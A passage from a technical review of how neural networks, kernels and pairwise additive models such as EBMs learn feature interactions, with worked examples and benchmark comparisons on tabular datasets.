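| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | d⁶ = 10¹² | d² = 10⁴ | 50% |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | d⁶ = 10¹² | d = 10² | 50% |

The network gains little over the kernel on the pure parity but far more on the staircase. Interaction order is the same in all three rows, so it does not predict how hard the function is to learn. Abbe and colleagues also trained a 300-neuron network on a function of 100 features that contained products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 of them. The network learned the four products one after another, with long plateaus in the error. It learned the product of 14 features in roughly 100⁴ steps, while the lower bound for a fixed kernel is on the order of 100¹⁴.

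The full conjecture is unproven. Abbe and colleagues prove a version for certain polynomials of normally distributed inputs, with the two layers trained separately and the weights kept within bounds. They also assume that the number of relevant columns stays fixed as d grows. If that number is large, a network may find all the relevant columns quickly and still struggle to fit a high-order product of them.

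For normally distributed inputs, the leap also depends on powers of a single feature. The function z³ − 3z of one feature has leap 3, because it is uncorrelated with z and with z². A network that sees each example once therefore needs about d² samples to find the direction of z, even though the function has no interactions.

### Reusing the same data

In practice, networks usually see each example many times. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that this repetition would reduce the number of samples needed for leap k only to about d^(k/2). *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) disproved the conjecture. For normally distributed inputs and a large class of targets, the network can find the relevant directions in two gradient steps on the same batch, using a number of samples proportional to d, whatever the leap.

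The second step works because the first step already used the same labels to change the weights, which in effect transforms the output. Suppose z is standard normal and y = z³ − 3z. The average of yz is 0, so a fresh batch gives no linear signal about the direction of z. But the average of y³z is 324, so the cube of the output reveals it. In simulations with 5,000 features and 15,000 samples, reusing the batch gave a clear correlation with the right direction after two steps, while fresh batches gave none. Both methods failed on an even polynomial of degree 4. If the output is the same for z and −z, no transformation of it can be correlated with z, so functions with this symmetry take longer to learn.

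Reusing a batch does not help in the same way with a parity. A parity's output is always +1 or −1, so any transformation of it is a linear function of it and carries no new information. However, *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) reports that networks learn parities faster when they repeat a smaller dataset, but attributes this to sampling biases. One of its schedules starts with 0.1% of the examples that a single-pass run would use, repeats them 100 times, and then moves to larger sets. Counting repeats, it processes as many examples as the single-pass run, but at most 14% of them are distinct.

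Other work confirms that the result with fresh data reflected a limit of one training procedure. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that the number of samples needed to learn single-index targets depends on the learning rate. With two steps per batch and a small learning rate, the network needs as many samples as with fresh data. With a larger rate and suitable conditions, it needs only about d samples, which matches the count in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024).

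*The Generative Leap* (2025) replaces the leap with the generative leap, which allows any transformation of the output and is never larger than the original. For targets that depend on a few directions of normally distributed inputs, efficient learning takes about d^(k/2) samples, where k is the generative leap. According to *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025), almost all common targets of this kind have a generative leap of at most 2, so a number of samples proportional to d is enough.

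### Kernels and networks on images

The measured gap between kernels and networks on images is much smaller than these theorems might suggest. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora, Du and colleagues computed the tangent kernel of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 10 percentage points above the best earlier kernel result and only 6 points below that of the corresponding network trained without extras such as batch normalization. In *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019), Li, Wang and colleagues raised the best accuracy of a fixed kernel from around 78% to 89% by averaging over small shifts of the image and adding mirrored copies. This matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012.

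By 2023, Adlam and colleagues had fit kernels to a version of CIFAR-10 enlarged twenty-fold with altered copies of its images. They compared the results with published accuracies for networks of the same types.

| Architecture | Kernel | Network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% | 5.3 |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 81.3% | 85.6% | 4.3 |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 91.2% | 96.0% | 4.8 |

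Training the features raises accuracy by about five points for each architecture. In the last row, this more than halves the error rate, from 8.8% for the kernel to 4.0% for the network. But changing the kernel's architecture adds 27 points. A convolutional kernel compares small patches of two images, and pooling then combines the results across positions. This structure is fixed before training, and it raises accuracy on these images more than feature learning does.

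The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the networks came from other studies and their training images were altered in different ways. On the synthetic images, the pooled kernel reached 89.5% accuracy with 1.6 million training images, and a ResNet-18, a different convolutional network, reached 89.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, the kernel reached 44.7%. Two networks that, like the kernel, trained without altered copies of the images reached 43.1% and 45.4%.

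The gap between a kernel and a network measures the value of adapting the features, along with the usual differences in fitting. It doesn't measure the value of high-order interactions, because both models can combine many pixels with no cap on order. Kernels that are low-degree polynomials in the pixels of each patch come closer to testing interaction order on images.

### Kernels that learn features

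Feature learning can also be added to a kernel. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduces recursive feature machines, which alternate between two steps:

1. Fit an ordinary kernel method to the data.
2. Measure how strongly the fitted predictor changes in each direction, stretch the inputs along the directions where it changes most, shrink the others, and return to step 1.

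The second step uses the average gradient outer product. It takes the gradient of the predictor at each training input, multiplies it by its own transpose to get a d × d matrix, and averages these matrices over the data. If the predictor is x₁² and x₁ has variance 1, the matrix has a 4 in its first diagonal entry and zeros everywhere else. Rescaling the inputs with this matrix removes all columns except the first. The kernel then works in far fewer effective dimensions, so it can fit a higher-degree polynomial with the same number of samples.

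On 121 tabular classification datasets, recursive feature machines had higher average accuracy than the neural tangent kernel and the Laplace kernel, a standard kernel that decays exponentially with distance. The comparison with the Laplace kernel isolates the effect of feature learning well, because a recursive feature machine without its feature-learning step is a Laplace kernel method.

In *xRFM*, Beaglehole, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) adapt recursive feature machines to larger tables. They split the data with a single binary tree until each part has at most about 60,000 rows, then train a separate machine on each part. The method can also use only the diagonal of the gradient matrix, which rescales the original columns without mixing them. This gives up rotation invariance. Beaglehole and colleagues justify the change by citing Grinsztajn and colleagues' finding that each column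 of a table usually has its own meaning.

On the 100 regression datasets of the TALENT benchmark, xRFM had the lowest error of 32 methods, including tuned boosted trees and TabPFN-v2, a transformer pretrained on many tables. It came third on the 200 classification datasets. On 17 larger datasets of 70,000 to 500,000 rows, it was best at regression and second at classification. It also significantly outperformed ordinary kernel ridge regression on the TALENT regression datasets (p < 0.0001). This comparison overstates the benefit of feature learning, because xRFM also has the tree and a wider choice of kernels.

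The tree lets the method learn different features for different rows. Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate this with a function that depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. The tree splits on x₀, and the method then learns the three relevant columns in each part. Although the two parts share no relevant columns, the function has only order 2, because each of the six columns interacts only with x₀. A flexible method's success on such data is therefore not evidence of high-order interactions.

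### Expressing a high order and learning it

Approximation, estimation and optimization error can each keep a model from using a high-order interaction, and parities show the difference between them. Suppose the output is the product of five unknown columns out of 30, where all columns are independent, take the values ±1 equally often, and have no noise. There are 142,506 possible sets of five, and each row of data rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 25 rows almost always identify the right set. A small network can represent this product, but if it is trained on each example only once, the number of rows it needs grows as the fourth power of the number of columns.

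Decision trees, the usual unrestricted models for tables, do worse on parities. A tree normally chooses splits that reduce the error immediately, but no single split does so in a balanced parity, so the tree picks columns at random. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that greedily grown trees need a number of samples exponential in d for any function of leap 2 or more. For leap 1 they need only about 2ˢ log d, where s is the number of relevant columns. If the conjecture about leaps is right, trees therefore need fewer samples than single-pass networks on staircases but far more on parities.

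Pure parities are probably rare in real tables because they require perfectly balanced features. If three independent features are each +1 in 75% of cases rather than half, single-feature effects explain one seventh of the variance of their product, and pairs explain another three sevenths. The theorems assume balanced features, but the same mechanism should let a network or a tree find these three columns one at a time. Lower-order effects like these make high-order interactions learnable, and networks tend to learn the low orders first.

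A model limited to low-order interactions can also use these traces, so it can partly reproduce the interactions that unrestricted models learn most easily. It could not learn an interaction without lower-order traces, and at realistic sample sizes the unrestricted model usually couldn't either. In that case the interaction would add nothing to the accuracy gap between the two models, however much of the output it explained.

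## How additive models with pairwise terms are fitted

A GA2M can predict poorly even on a task with no interactions above order 2, because an algorithm has to use limited data to choose the pairs and to estimate the curves for single features and the surfaces for pairs. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced GA2Ms and a procedure for fitting them. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced a Python package of the same name, which includes a fast implementation of that procedure called the explainable boosting machine (EBM).

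### Curves for single features

An EBM first divides the range of each numerical feature into bins with roughly equal numbers of rows. By default, it uses up to 1,024 bins for a feature's own curve and up to 64 bins per feature for a pair's surface, according to InterpretML's documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*. Each curve is a table with one number per bin, and each surface is a grid of at most 4,096 numbers. To make a prediction, the model looks up one number in each curve and surface, adds them to a constant and applies the inverse link function.

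The curves start flat and change through boosting. The algorithm calculates the residuals, which are the actual outcomes minus the current predictions, and fits a very small tree to them that splits on only one feature. Suppose the feature is age, the best cut is at 50, and the average residual is −2 below it and +3 above it. The algorithm multiplies these averages by a learning rate, 0.04 by default, so it adds −0.08 to every bin of the age curve below 50 and +0.12 to every bin above. Then it recalculates the residuals and moves on to the next feature. A round covers every feature once, and training can take thousands of rounds. Since no tree uses two features, the sum of the trees has order 1.

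The rotation and the low learning rate make the order of the features unimportant. If two columns carry nearly the same information, one large step would assign the whole effect to whichever came first, while many small alternating steps divide it between them. But the package has not used strict rotation by default since February 2024. A developer explains in *Some hyperparameter questions* on GitHub that pure rotation tended to overfit some features and underfit others. For every step taken in rotation, the current default takes ten on whichever features are expected to improve the model most.

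Each run sets aside 15% of the rows and stops when the error on them no longer improves. The algorithm repeats the fit 16 times with different rows set aside and averages the resulting curves, a form of bagging. Jumps that depend on a few rows differ between runs, so averaging smooths them out. The spread between runs provides error bars.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, show that this kind of boosting converges to a feature-by-feature kernel ridge regression if a moving average replaces the sum of the trees. For a GAM whose curves have bounded slopes, the mean squared error is of the order of p/n^(2/3) for p features and n rows. This error grows only in proportion to the number of features, whereas a rotation-invariant kernel can need far more data as features are added.

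### Pairs fitted to the residuals

After fitting the curves, the EBM freezes them and fits the pairs to the residuals. Lou and colleagues would ideally refit the whole model after adding each pair, but this is too slow for large datasets, so they rank all the pairs once and keep as many as their computing power allows. By default, the package currently keeps 0.9 times as many pairs as there are features, which for 30 features means 27 of the 435 possible pairs.

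Ordinary decision trees work poorly at this stage for the same reason they work poorly on parities. The single-feature curves already account for whatever a cut on one feature could explain, so an ordinary tree's first cut would be close to random. Instead, the algorithm tries every cut on one feature and, for each, finds the best cut on the other feature on each side. It then swaps the two features, repeats the search and keeps the better tree. This tree has three cuts and four leaves and uses only the two features. Boosting adds up many such trees for each selected pair.

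### The FAST test

FAST is the test that ranks the pairs. For each pair, it works as follows:

1. Cut the range of each feature once, which divides the plane of the two features into four quadrants.
2. Predict the average residual in each quadrant.
3. Record how much these four constants reduce the squared error.
4. Try the other combinations of cuts and keep the largest reduction as the pair's score.

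With running totals, the search needs only one pass through the data to find the four averages for every combination of cuts. On a dataset with ten features and 10,000 rows, FAST ranked all 45 pairs in less than a second after the curves had been fitted. The method that Lou and colleagues considered probably the most accurate took almost a week.

Four constants can miss a strong interaction, though. Suppose there are four independent features, each with four equally common values, and two interactions remain in the residuals. The interaction between features 1 and 2 adds 0.5 when both values are in the same half of their ranges (1–2 or 3–4) and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. The interaction between features 3 and 4 forms a checkerboard:

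| | x₄ = 1 | x₄ = 2 | x₄ = 3 | x₄ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ = 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| x₃ = 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| x₃ = 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| x₃ = 4 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The mean squared residual is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. For features 1 and 2, cuts in the middle give quadrants with averages of +0.5 and −0.5, which removes the pair's whole contribution. For features 3 and 4, cuts in the middle don't reduce the error, because every quadrant contains two cells of each sign. The best cuts isolate one corner cell, which gives quadrant averages of 1, −1/3, −1/3 and 1/9 and reduces the error by only 1/9.

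| Pair | Reduction recorded by FAST | Reduction if the model includes the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

A model limited to one pair would choose features 1 and 2 and have an error of 1.00, whereas choosing features 3 and 4 would leave an error of 0.25. Boosted trees could learn the checkerboard in features 3 and 4, because successive trees can cut in different places, but FAST excludes that pair before boosting starts. If each feature had eight values instead of four, the reduction FAST records for the checkerboard would be only 0.02.

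Lou and colleagues tested FAST on a known function of ten features with 11 interacting pairs. With 10,000 rows, FAST ranked ten of the interacting pairs above every false pair. The other one, which involved a weak feature, ranked below at least one false pair. A larger test with 100 features, and so 4,950 possible pairs, needed much more data. The ranking's average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, rose above 0.7 only with about a million rows.

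Correlated features also produce false pairs. If x₁ interacts with x₂ and x₆ is nearly a copy of x₁, then the pair (x₆, x₂) also scores highly. In the test by Lou and colleagues, the weight of such a false pair shrank quickly during boosting, but a false pair can still displace a real one when only a few are selected. Charran (2023) reports in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* that redundant pairs and single dominant features distort the interactions an EBM selects, and that other selection methods gave better accuracy on three benchmark datasets.

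### Neural versions

*Neural additive models* replace the boosted trees with a small neural network for each feature and add up the outputs, which keeps the interaction order at 1.

Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth curves, but real data often contain jumps. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) therefore introduces a hidden unit that multiplies its shifted input by eʷ instead of w, so a small change in w can make the curve much steeper. On MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive-care patients, these units produced jumpier curves than standard ones but about the same accuracy. *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022), which extends the approach beyond single features, argues that these units often fail to train. Because eʷ is always positive, a unit followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has no output and no gradient whenever its shifted input is negative.

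*GAMI-Net* adds a network with two inputs for each selected pair. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, train it in three stages:

1. Train all the single-feature networks together, and remove those that do not help on validation data.
2. Rank the pairs with FAST on the residuals, train networks for the best ones, and again remove those that do not help.
3. Train all the remaining networks together for a short time.

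A heredity rule restricts the pairs in stage 2 to those with at least one feature that survived stage 1. If 10 of 30 features survive, this leaves 245 of the 435 pairs to test. Yang and colleagues justify the rule by saying that it reduces computation and makes the model easier to interpret, and they cite a survey of published experiments in which interactions mostly followed it. But the rule excludes an interaction between two features that have no effects of their own. If the outcome is x₁x₂ and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, both curves are flat, so GAMI-Net would probably remove them and never test the pair.

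GAMI-Net also has a marginal clarity penalty, which discourages a surface from repeating what a curve already expresses. GAMI-Net multiplies the curve's value by the surface's value for each row, averages the products and takes the absolute value. For the same two features, if the curve is x₁ and the surface is x₁ + x₁x₂, the result is 1. If the surface is only x₁x₂, it is 0. The penalty compares the surface only with the fitted curve, so other single-feature effects in the surface can go unpenalized. For example, when x₁ has a symmetric distribution and the curve is x₁, an x₁² term in the surface has zero correlation with the curve and adds nothing to the penalty.

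*NODE-GAM* modifies NODE, a deep network built from soft decision trees that gradient descent can train. In NODE, each tree can split on weighted mixtures of features, and trees in later layers receive the outputs of earlier trees, so the order can grow from layer to layer. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, block this growth in two places:

- Within a tree, the weights that select features become sharper during training until each tree uses a single feature at every depth, or at most two in the pairwise version.
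- Between trees, a gate multiplies each connection by the overlap between the two trees' feature choices. By the end of this sharpening, it is 1 if they use the same feature, or the same pair, and 0 otherwise.

Without the gate, a tree on features 1 and 2 could feed its output to a tree on features 2 and 3, creating a three-way interaction. The network is limited to pairs only once the weights have finished sharpening, and early in training it still mixes features freely. But gradient descent selects the pairs while fitting them, so NODE-GAM does not need FAST.

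### Purification

A fitted surface can contain effects that belong in the curves, and purification moves them there without changing any prediction. Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm represents each pair's surface as a grid of numbers. It takes the average of each row, weighted by how common its cells are, subtracts it from the row and adds it to the curve of the row's feature. It does the same for columns and repeats until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the constant.

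Take two features that are 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and an outcome that is 1 only when both are 1 (a logical AND). A surface with entries 0, 0, 0 and 1 reproduces it without any curves. Purification proceeds as follows:

| Step | Surface for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
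| Move row averages | 0, 0, −0.5, +0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Move column averages | +0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | 0, 0.5 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0 |
| Move curve average | +0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0.25 |

The two curves and the surface each explain a third of this outcome's variance, so a GAM could capture two thirds of it. A logical OR, which is 1 when at least one feature is 1, has the same two curves and differs from AND only in the constant and the sign of the surface.

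Purification needs only one pass when all cells are equally common. Otherwise the algorithm repeats the pass, though in Lengerich and colleagues' simulations almost all the movement happened in the first one. The result depends on the assumed distribution of the data. On records of criminal defendants, changing this distribution altered the size and occasionally the sign of the single-feature effects. On Californian house prices, the raw surface for latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this pattern.

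The purification algorithm made large changes to boosted trees of depth two, which give curves no priority over surfaces. It made smaller changes to GA2Ms that fit the curves first, although one blood-test curve in a model of hospital deaths still shifted noticeably. Some purified curves were more jagged, and since the predictions had not changed, the surfaces must already have contained this noise. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that stronger regularization of the surfaces could improve accuracy, and in preliminary tests simpler curves were sometimes modestly more accurate.

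### Four algorithms on known functions

Hu and colleagues compared three pairwise models with an unrestricted one, XGBoost, a popular package for gradient-boosted trees. They used data generated from known functions, so they knew the true interactions. The pairwise models were an EBM, GAMI-Net and their own new method, GAMI-Lin-T. GAMI-Lin-T boosts trees that fit lines or splines in each leaf instead of constants, and it repeats the cycle of fitting curves, ranking pairs and fitting pairs up to five times. Two of the five researchers had also developed GAMI-Net, and none had developed the EBM.

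Each dataset had 30 normally distributed features, ten of which affected the target. The noise had a variance of 0.25, so no model could be expected to reach a lower mean squared error. The table shows the test error with 250,000 training rows.

| Interactions in the function | Correlation | XGBoost | GAMI-Lin-T | GAMI-Net | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 products of two features | 0 | 0.349 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.263 |
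| | 0.5 | 0.454 | 0.270 | 0.266 | 0.690 |
| 8 pairs of varied shapes | 0 | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.257 | 0.261 |
| | 0.5 | 0.344 | 0.260 | 0.311 | 0.355 |
| 4 pairs, two with sine waves | 0 | 0.311 | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.263 |
| | 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.271 | 0.445 | 0.461 |
| 6 pairs and 2 triples | 0 | 0.337 | 0.559 | 0.553 | 0.570 |
| | 0.5 | 0.386 | 0.337 | 0.335 | 0.764 |

When the features are uncorrelated and the function has no interactions above order 2, the three pairwise models come within about 0.013 of the noise floor and within 0.007 of each other. XGBoost is clearly worse, even though it can represent the same functions, because it uses some of the data to fit interactions that do not exist.

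The function with three-way interactions shows how much accuracy a model loses when it is limited to pairs. With uncorrelated features, the third-order parts have a variance of about 0.3, so a pairwise model's error can't fall much below 0.55. All three pairwise models come close to that, while XGBoost reaches 0.337. The gap between XGBoost and the best pairwise model grew from 0.073 with 25,000 training rows to 0.216 with 250,000, because XGBoost needed the additional data to learn the three-way interactions. When the features are correlated, single-feature curves and pairwise terms can approximate much of the three-way interactions, and two of the pairwise models outperform XGBoost.

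Most of the large differences between the pairwise models come from pair selection and the order of fitting. On the function with sine waves and correlated features, FAST missed both sine pairs, for much the same reason as it missed the checkerboard, so the EBM and GAMI-Net left them out. Their combined variance of about 0.19 accounts for nearly all of the difference between GAMI-Net's error and GAMI-Lin-T's. On the function with eight pairs, FAST missed two weak pairs because false pairs, created by correlation with stronger pairs, ranked above them. GAMI-Lin-T found both in its second round, after fitting the stronger pairs.

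The EBM's error of 0.690 on the first function has a different cause, since it had selected all 45 pairs. When features are correlated, curves fitted first absorb part of the interactions. The EBM then freezes these curves, while GAMI-Lin-T adjusts them again and GAMI-Net retrains everything together at the end. A better model of the same form exists, so the EBM's error comes from optimization rather than from the limit to pairwise terms. The simulations date from 2023 and may not reflect the package's default settings, which have since changed. The documentation now also describes an option to boost curves and pairs together.

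Smoothness and regularization explain smaller differences. EBM curves are step functions and were wigglier than GAMI-Net's continuous curves. GAMI-Net also had the smallest gap between training and test error. With only 25,000 training rows and correlated features, GAMI-Net's error on the first function was 0.290, against 0.318 for GAMI-Lin-T. Smoothness helps here because most of the true effects are smooth. Chang and colleagues instead chose a tree-like network, to match the quick jumps they see in real data. Because the EBM rotates through all features, it also updates the curves of irrelevant ones, whereas GAMI-Net removes them and GAMI-Lin-T updates only the most useful feature at each step.

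These differences can change how much a cap on interaction order appears to reduce accuracy. The first function with correlated features has no interaction above order 2. On it, the EBM's error is 0.236 higher than XGBoost's, and GAMI-Net's is 0.188 lower. The EBM's result alone would look like strong evidence of high-order interaction.

The choice of algorithm mattered much less on real data. Hu and colleagues also predicted which of a million mortgage accounts would run into trouble, using more than 50 features. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random troubled loan above a random sound one. XGBoost scored 0.861, GAMI-Lin-T 0.856, the EBM 0.853 and GAMI-Net 0.850, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across ten splits of the data. The EBM omitted two of the four interactions that GAMI-Lin-T ranked highest, yet its AUC was only 0.003 lower.

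## Benchmarks of pairwise models against unrestricted ones on tabular data

The small gap on Hu and colleagues' mortgage data is weak evidence about tabular data in general, because it comes from a single dataset. The larger comparisons disagree with each other. In the most careful one, tuned boosted trees beat the EBM on most datasets, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot. In another, an untuned pairwise spline model ranks above most of its competitors.

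### TabArena

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, inspected 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. They dropped duplicates, tables derived from images or text, data generated by a formula, datasets that need a split by time, and tables with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training rows. They then ran 16 models. For most models, they scored the default settings and 200 random configurations by eight-fold cross-validation, and also formed a weighted average of each model's configurations (post-hoc ensembling). The EBM's developers provided its search space, so careless tuning probably doesn't explain its results.

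The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, in which a model gains points when it has a lower error than another model on a dataset. A model rated D points below another should have the lower error on a share 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of datasets, so a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Erickson and colleagues fix the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000. They also report "improvability", the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's, averaged over the datasets.

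| Model (tuned and ensembled) | Type | Elo | Expected share of datasets on which the EBM wins | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1,569 | 17% | 6.4% |
| TabM | neural network | 1,552 | 18% | 6.7% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,532 | 20% | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,489 | 24% | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1,446 | 29% | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | pretrained transformer | 1,414 | 33% | 8.3% |
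| EBM | pairwise | 1,292 | – | 14.4% |
| Random forest | averaged trees | 1,201 | 63% | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | order 1 | 919 | 90% | 30.6% |

TabPFNv2's rating is too low because it could handle only 33 of the 51 datasets, and Erickson and colleagues gave it the default random forest's score on the other 18. It clearly led on the 33 it could handle. All of these ratings come from the 2025 first version of the leaderboard, and they change as the maintainers add new models.

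The EBM ranks above random forests, which have no limit on interaction order, so the limit lowers accuracy less than using a mediocre method instead of a good one to fit trees. The EBM still ranks well below the best unrestricted tree models and neural networks.

### The size of the gap

Elo ratings reflect wins but not their margins. The margins can be measured by dividing the EBM's error by LightGBM's on each dataset, using the scores that Erickson and colleagues list for the tuned and ensembled versions. The error is 1 − AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, log loss (a penalty on badly calibrated probabilities) for three or more classes, and root-mean-square error for numerical outcomes. The EBM had the lower error on 8 datasets, the higher error on 37, and the same error to the printed precision on 6. If each tie counts as half a win, the EBM won on 22% of the datasets, close to the 20% that the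 ratings imply.

The EBM's median excess error over LightGBM was about 3% across the 51 datasets. Its error was lower than LightGBM's or within 2.5% of it on 25 datasets, but more than 10% higher on 15.

| Group of datasets | Number | Median excess error of the EBM | Datasets with an excess above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no outcome | 30 | 1.6% | 4 |
| Numerical outcome | 13 | 10.3% | 7 |
| Three or more classes | 8 | 7% | 4 |
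| Fewer than 10,000 rows | 29 | 2.2% | 6 |
| 10,000 rows or more | 22 | 6.5% | 9 |

The last two rows fit the idea that limiting interactions reduces estimation error and that this benefit shrinks as the data grow, but the evidence is weak because the large and small datasets differ in many other ways. The percentages in the first three rows use different scales, so the contrast between yes-or-no and numerical outcomes may partly be an artefact of the error measure.

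The results on the eight datasets with three or more classes are hard to interpret because the EBM may have run without pair terms on them. On one, which concerns phishing websites, its log loss was 0.357, almost the same as the linear model's 0.358, while LightGBM reached 0.247. An EBM with useful pair terms would probably have beaten the linear model by more. If the pair terms were missing, these results apply to a model limited to one feature per term. Without these datasets, the median excess is 2.3%.

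### Datasets on which the cap clearly hurts

The largest losses that seem to come from genuine interactions are on six datasets with one of the other two kinds of outcome. The table includes the best single model of any kind. The last column gives the EBM's improvement over the linear model as a share of the best model's improvement, measured in squared error for the first four datasets and in AUC for the other two.

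| Dataset | Rows | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | Best model | EBM's share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure (error) | 45,730 | 5.14 | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 48% |
| Noise of an aerofoil (error) | 1,503 | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 88% |
| Miami house prices (error) | 13,776 | 17,554 | 9,823 | 7,961 | 7,711 | 85% |
| Diamond prices (error) | 53,940 | 1,144 | 612 | 519 | 510 | 89% |
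| Use of in-car coupons (AUC) | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 | 62% |
| Airline satisfaction (AUC) | 129,880 | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 70% |

The protein dataset is the strongest case. The EBM achieves less than half of the possible improvement there, even though the dataset has plenty of rows and only nine features, so all 36 pairs are easy to include. The two models with the lowest errors on it, TabDPT and ModernNCA, both predict from training rows that resemble the new one. That suggests irregular local structure, which may not consist of a few three-way terms.

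On the aerofoil, Miami and diamond data, the EBM's error is 18% to 33% higher than LightGBM's, but the EBM still achieves more than 80% of LightGBM's improvement over a linear model. Relative differences in error look large when little variance remains to be explained. Someone choosing a model to value houses may care about the 23% higher error on the Miami data, but the 85% share of the improvement is a better measure of how much of the function is high-order.

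Some large losses have little to do with interaction order. On a dataset of Amazon employees' access requests, the EBM's AUC was 0.842 and LightGBM's was 0.858. Logistic regression, a model of order 1, reached 0.851, so the EBM's treatment of the data is at fault. Every feature in this dataset is categorical, and CatBoost, which has a special method for categories, reached 0.883. On QSAR-TID-11, a set of molecules with 1,024 features and 5,742 rows, the EBM's error was 13% above LightGBM's, and even a nearest-neighbour model did better than the EBM. The table has 523,776 possible feature pairs, so a step that selects the useful ones is likely to fail.

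### A spline model on the TALENT benchmark

Like the EBM, CoGA2M is a pairwise model. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built it in *Rethinking GA2Ms* from splines with 4, 16 and 64 knots. It includes every pair of features, and each pair's surface is a weighted sum of products of single-feature splines. They ran it on the 300 datasets of TALENT, the benchmark Beaglehole and colleagues used to test xRFM, and compared its results with those TALENT supplies for other models.

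CoGA2M came 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in both binary and multi-class classification. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe this as the top third, though the regression rank falls just outside it. They did no hyperparameter search for CoGA2M, whereas the other models had extensive tuning, and they encoded categories as evenly spaced numbers, which probably hurt CoGA2M on tables with many categories. On the other hand, they ranked classifiers by accuracy, which counts only whether the most likely class is right, so two models with the same accuracy can still differ in AUC or log loss, the measures used in TabArena.

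On ordinary test data from 40 regression datasets with only numerical features, CoGA2M had a higher R² (the share of variance explained) than LightGBM on 23. In TabArena, the EBM beat LightGBM on one of the 13 regression datasets. Five datasets appear in both comparisons. Their R² values can be converted into relative errors, because the ratio of two models' root-mean-square errors is the square root of the ratio of their unexplained variances.

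| Dataset | EBM's error relative to LightGBM's (TabArena) | CoGA2M's error relative to LightGBM's |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of an aerofoil | +33% | +14% |
| Miami house prices | +23% | −3% |
| Californian house prices | +8% | +9% |
| Strength of concrete | +4% | −15% |
| Prices of used Fiat 500s | +2% | −8% |

Only the California gap is about the same in both columns. Two pairwise models with very different shape functions trail LightGBM there by 8% or 9%, so the limit to pairwise interactions is a plausible cause. The Miami gap disappears when smooth splines replace the EBM's step functions, so much of it probably came from how the EBM fits the data. The comparison is rough because the two studies split the data differently and TabArena's LightGBM is an ensemble of tuned configurations, which makes it a stronger baseline.

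CoGA2M was much less accurate than LightGBM on two datasets. On Kin8nm, which simulates a robot arm with eight joints, CoGA2M explained 61% of the variance and LightGBM explained 82%, so CoGA2M's error was about 49% higher. High-order interactions are easy to understand here, because the position of each link depends on the angles of all the joints before it. On Pole, CoGA2M explained 95.8% of the variance and LightGBM explained 98.9%, so CoGA2M's error was nearly twice LightGBM's. Dimitriadis and colleagues also tried terms with three features in initial experiments, but these required too much computation and didn't improve accuracy significantly.

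### Regions missing from the training data

Limiting a model to pairwise interactions could help more when it has to predict for combinations of values that are absent from the training data. Suppose no training row has high values for three particular features at once. The data then provide no direct evidence for fitting an unrestricted model to that case. They may still be enough to fit a pairwise model, but only if each pair of features is high together in other rows and the true function has no important interaction among all three.

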